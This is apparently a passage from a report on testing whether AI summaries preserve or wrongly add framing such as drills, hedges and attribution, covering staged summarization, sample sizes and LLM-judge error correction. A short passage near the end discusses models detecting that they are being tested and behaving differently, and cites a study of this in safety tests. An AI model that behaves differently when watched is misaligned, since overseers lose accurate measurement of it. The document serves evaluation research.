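The second summarizer gets a perfect score on the first measure, but its readers can't tell a real flood from a rumour. If we averaged the share of frames kept and the share of literal items left unframed, the last two summarizers would both score 50 percent, although they make opposite mistakes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports results for real and invented things separately, because a model can fail by doubting the real ones or by accepting the invented ones.

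The first measure counts "The dam reportedly failed" as keeping a frame, but the sentence turns a drill into a rumour, which is still a stance error. The results should therefore list changes from one frame to another separately, along with wrong answers to "Who says so?"

A language model used as the rater may not treat "reportedly" as a person would. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that AI agents running on most of the five models tested acted on a claim with "reportedly" much as they did on a plain assertion. Given the statement that a dam reportedly failed, such a rater might answer that it did fail, so people should check a sample of its answers.

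### When software shortens the source first

Suppose a 10,000-word log mentions the drill only in its first line, and software cuts the log into five equal passages before a model summarizes each one separately. Four of the passages contain no sign of a drill. If the dam's failure is equally likely to appear in any of the five, there is an 80 percent chance that the model summarizes it without any evidence that it was part of a drill.

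Even an excellent model would then report a flood, so the test has to cover the whole system, not just the model. We can confirm the cause by adding the first line to every passage and rerunning the test.

Summarizing in stages adds another risk. The software has a model summarize each passage, then has it summarize those summaries, and so on. If each stage keeps 95 percent of the frames, and the losses are independent, three stages keep

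0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or about 86 percent. A later stage can't restore a lost frame unless it sees the source.

Hu measured how often individual steps dropped the unverified status of a claim. Five summarizers dropped it in 10 to 13 percent of their outputs, and models that shortened notes for an agent's memory dropped it in 36 to 90 percent. The memory models were small and fairly old, and all the claims were about authorization, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. But they suggest that a system can pass a test of its summarizer and still lose many frames when it stores the result.

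Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. Both rewrote all ten tentative remarks as plain facts, while a store that kept the original wording rewrote none. The sample was small and both products used the same model to extract facts, so other products may do better.

General studies of summary quality also give reasons to test staged systems separately. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) found that methods that shorten the sources first usually did worse than giving the model the full text. The best intermediate summaries also covered more of the important information than the final one. The effect of staging may depend on the kind of document, since *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites a study in which it helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other field tested.

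A test of a system that summarizes in stages should therefore save the intermediate summaries, so we can see where each frame disappeared. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) uses a similar design to study what agents learn during a task. It compares a summary of the evidence with a summary of a summary and checks each statement against the truth.

The test can also include possible remedies. One is to put relevant parts of the source back in when merging summaries, which made the results of Llama 3.1 models more faithful in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025). Another is to store the frame in its own field. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), restrictions on what an agent could do sometimes weakened when software shortened the messages containing them, but they survived in all 72 comparison trials that passed them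 on as explicit fields.

To test whether staging does harm, we can summarize the same 100 framed documents both in stages and from the whole text. Suppose both summaries keep the frame for 80 documents, only the whole-text summary keeps it for 15, only the staged summary keeps it for 3, and neither keeps it for 2. The 82 documents with the same result either way don't show which method is better. If staging had no effect, the other 18 should split about evenly, like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would happen less than 1 percent of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Zahraei and colleagues used on their pairs.

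### How many summaries are enough?

Even with perfect raters, a sample gives only an estimate. If a model keeps 153 of 180 frames, or 85 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 89 percent. For 19 false framings out of 190, or 10 percent, it runs from about 6 to 15 percent. Another model that kept 88 percent of frames in a test of the same size might not be any better.

A perfect result is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model makes no errors in 300 trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean result is

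p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model makes no stance errors in 300 trials, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true error rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten rewordings each of 30 stories provide less information than 300 separate stories, because whatever confuses the model in one version will probably confuse it in the others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had the same problem with many comparisons drawn from 82 scientific papers, so it calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers. A stance test can resample whole stories in the same way.

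### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With thousands of summaries, a language model will have to do most of the rating, and it makes mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for these mistakes with a 1978 formula that uses the model's sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) and specificity (the share of correct summaries it marks as correct).

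Suppose a judge flags 8 percent of summaries, and we know that it catches 80 percent of real errors and clears 95 percent of correct summaries. If the true error rate is e, the flags come from two sources:

flagged = errors caught + correct summaries flagged by mistake

0.08 = 0.80e + 0.05(1 − e)

0.08 = 0.05 + 0.75e

e = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

The true rate is 4 percent, half of what the judge reported. In general,

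e = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

We can check the result by counting 1,000 summaries:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Correct summaries | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Most of the flags are false alarms because correct summaries are much more common than incorrect ones. The corrected rate therefore depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be zero if the judge cleared 92 percent of correct summaries instead of 95, and 7.7 percent if it cleared 98.

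Real judges make enough mistakes to affect how a flag rate should be read. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a judge that gave a simple verdict passed 91.1 percent of the consistent summaries in one dataset and caught 76.0 percent of the inconsistent ones. That judge would wrongly flag about 9 percent of a perfect summarizer's summaries, so a flag rate of 8 percent would not be evidence of errors.

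To estimate the two rates, people have to label a sample that the judge has also graded. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That many labels isn't enough when errors are rare. By their variance formula, labelling 100 correct and 100 faulty summaries would give our 4 percent a margin of about 5.5 points either way, however many summaries the judge graded. With 1,000 correct summaries, the margin shrinks to about 1.8 points. Most of the labels should therefore go to correct summaries, to measure how often the judge wrongly flags them.

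Faulty summaries are harder to collect. We could plant errors by rewriting forecasts as facts, as Bai and colleagues did, but planted errors may be easier to find than those that summarizers make on their own. Sensitivity measured on planted errors could then be too high, which would make the corrected error rate too low.

A formula can't correct for a very weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, because its denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that when a judge misses most errors, a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true error rate.

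A stricter judge also flags more correct summaries. *From Tokens to Semantics* flags a summary if GPT-4.1 flags it in either of two judgements. If both judgements had the rates in our example and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96 percent of errors but flag nearly 10 percent of correct summaries.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* describes a language model revising its own checklist for summaries. The model added a question about whether the summary treats hypotheticals, jokes and reported speech as such, and the share of consistent summaries that passed the checklist fell from 78.4 to 54.9 percent. The same revision added other questions and tightened existing ones, so the stance question may not have caused the drop, but anyone who adds one should measure again how often the checklist fails consistent summaries.

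The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every kind of text. A judge may recognize "in a drill" more reliably than irony, so the labelled sample should cover each kind of frame.

### What error rate is acceptable?

The limit has to depend on how people use the summaries. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which publishes guidance for hospitals, says in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* that no validated universal threshold exists for errors in AI-written notes. It tells each organization to set its own maximum in advance and to aim for no known clinically significant errors by the time a clinician signs the note.

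A rule of "no known errors" covers only the mistakes somebody has found, and testing a sample can't prove that the error rate is zero. Even a low rate can mean many errors. Suppose a hospital produces 2,000 notes a day, each with five framed items, such as a possible diagnosis or a relative's illness. A system that keeps the framing of 99 percent of these items would still lose it for 100 a day.

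Both measures need a limit, because either kind of error can do harm:

| Use | Frame loss | False framing |
|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | "May have pneumonia" becomes "has pneumonia" | "Allergic to penicillin" becomes "may be allergic to penicillin" |
| Court papers | "The plaintiff alleges that the inspector was drunk" becomes "The inspector was drunk" | "The court found that the company lied" becomes "The company allegedly lied" |
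| News alerts | A drill becomes a flood | "Police ordered residents to leave" becomes "Police may order residents to leave" |

Summaries of court papers also need a strict limit on claims attributed to the wrong person, since a claim by one side's lawyer and a finding by the judge have very different consequences. A news alert may reach a million people who never open the article. But a newsroom sends few alerts, so an editor can check each one against its source, which may be safer than relying on a low average error rate.

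Errors also differ in severity within a single use. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a trial at UC Davis Health of software that drafts notes from recordings of visits. Physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a 1 to an error that attributed a clinician's comment about a side effect to the patient. They gave a 2 to an instruction to take a drug for one month, when continuing it depended on a condition. They gave a 1 to a statement that a referral would be placed when there was already an appointment, an error that resembles false framing. These errors could be more dangerous with another drug or patient, so a hospital should record severity as well as frequency.

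An organization should compare its chosen limit with the upper end of the confidence interval rather than the measured loss rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system loses fewer than 2 percent of frames, it needs 149 trials with no losses, or 236 with one. Choosing the limit before seeing the results makes it harder to excuse a system that narrowly fails.

### Would the results hold outside the test?

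Made-up documents can exaggerate or hide a problem. When Zahraei and colleagues moved from template documents to real Reddit posts, the most misleading type of error almost disappeared. A stance test should therefore include real texts with small edits, such as a press release about a real exercise, with and without the line that says it is an exercise.

Testing should also continue after release. CHAI's *Ambient AI* cites evidence that checks before deployment don't reliably predict how such systems behave in use. It recommends continuous monitoring, including "shadow" runs, in which a system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output.

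A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it treats the Ostrey dam as invented, it may call a literal report an exercise, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 called earnest documents parodies. The test would then overestimate how often the model applies false frames in ordinary use. A model that detects the test might instead track frames more carefully than usual, and the test would then underestimate both kinds of error.

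*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) discusses the same two biases in simulated safety tests and looks for signs of them in the models' written reasoning. This method works only if a model writes down its suspicions. Comparing invented places with real ones would give some evidence even when the model doesn't write them down.

Some texts have no single correct reading. "The crew radioed that the dam was gone" could be part of a drill, a false alarm or a disaster. Even experts can disagree. When three physicians graded answers in Stinard's test of medical questions, their agreement was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lee and colleagues' method, however, assumes that people agree or have settled their differences by a fixed rule.

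Before the test, we could ask several people to read each source and see whether they agree on its stance. We should keep the sources on which they disagree, because a summarizer most needs to be careful with those. We should score them separately and count a summary as correct if it leaves the question open.

Labor is a smaller obstacle. The 390 framed documents and their literal versions would produce 780 summaries, which one person could rate in 13 hours at a minute each. Showing an error rate below 0.1 percent would require writing 3,000 independent stories and spending at least 50 hours on rating.

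### What hospitals and newsrooms already do

UC Davis Health ran something close to the human part of this test before it introduced its note-writing software more widely. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used the software for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The rating form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. The physicians found at least one error with a severity of 4 or 5 in 19 of the rated notes, or 5.3 percent.

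The form had four categories: wrongly included or misattributed information, omissions, inventions and bias. A misattributed comment would usually go in the first, but a lost "if" had no obvious category. The physicians also rated notes of their own visits, so they could notice mistakes that no outsider would, but they could also fill in a missing condition from memory. It would be useful to add raters who saw only the note.

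Other groups have proposed more parts of such a test. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines human ratings, automatic measures, simulated cases and LLM judges. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, researchers at Suki, which sells AI scribe software, looked for a framework that finds errors sentence by sentence, measures agreement between raters and has a statistical rule for releasing a model. They concluded that none did all three. Suki has an interest in that conclusion because it is developing its own method.

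In news, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat its study of AI assistants regularly. The EBU and BBC also asked AI developers to publish their own error rates by language and market. If developers published error rates for stance, they would need to report frames kept and false framing separately, and none of these hospital or newsroom procedures does that.
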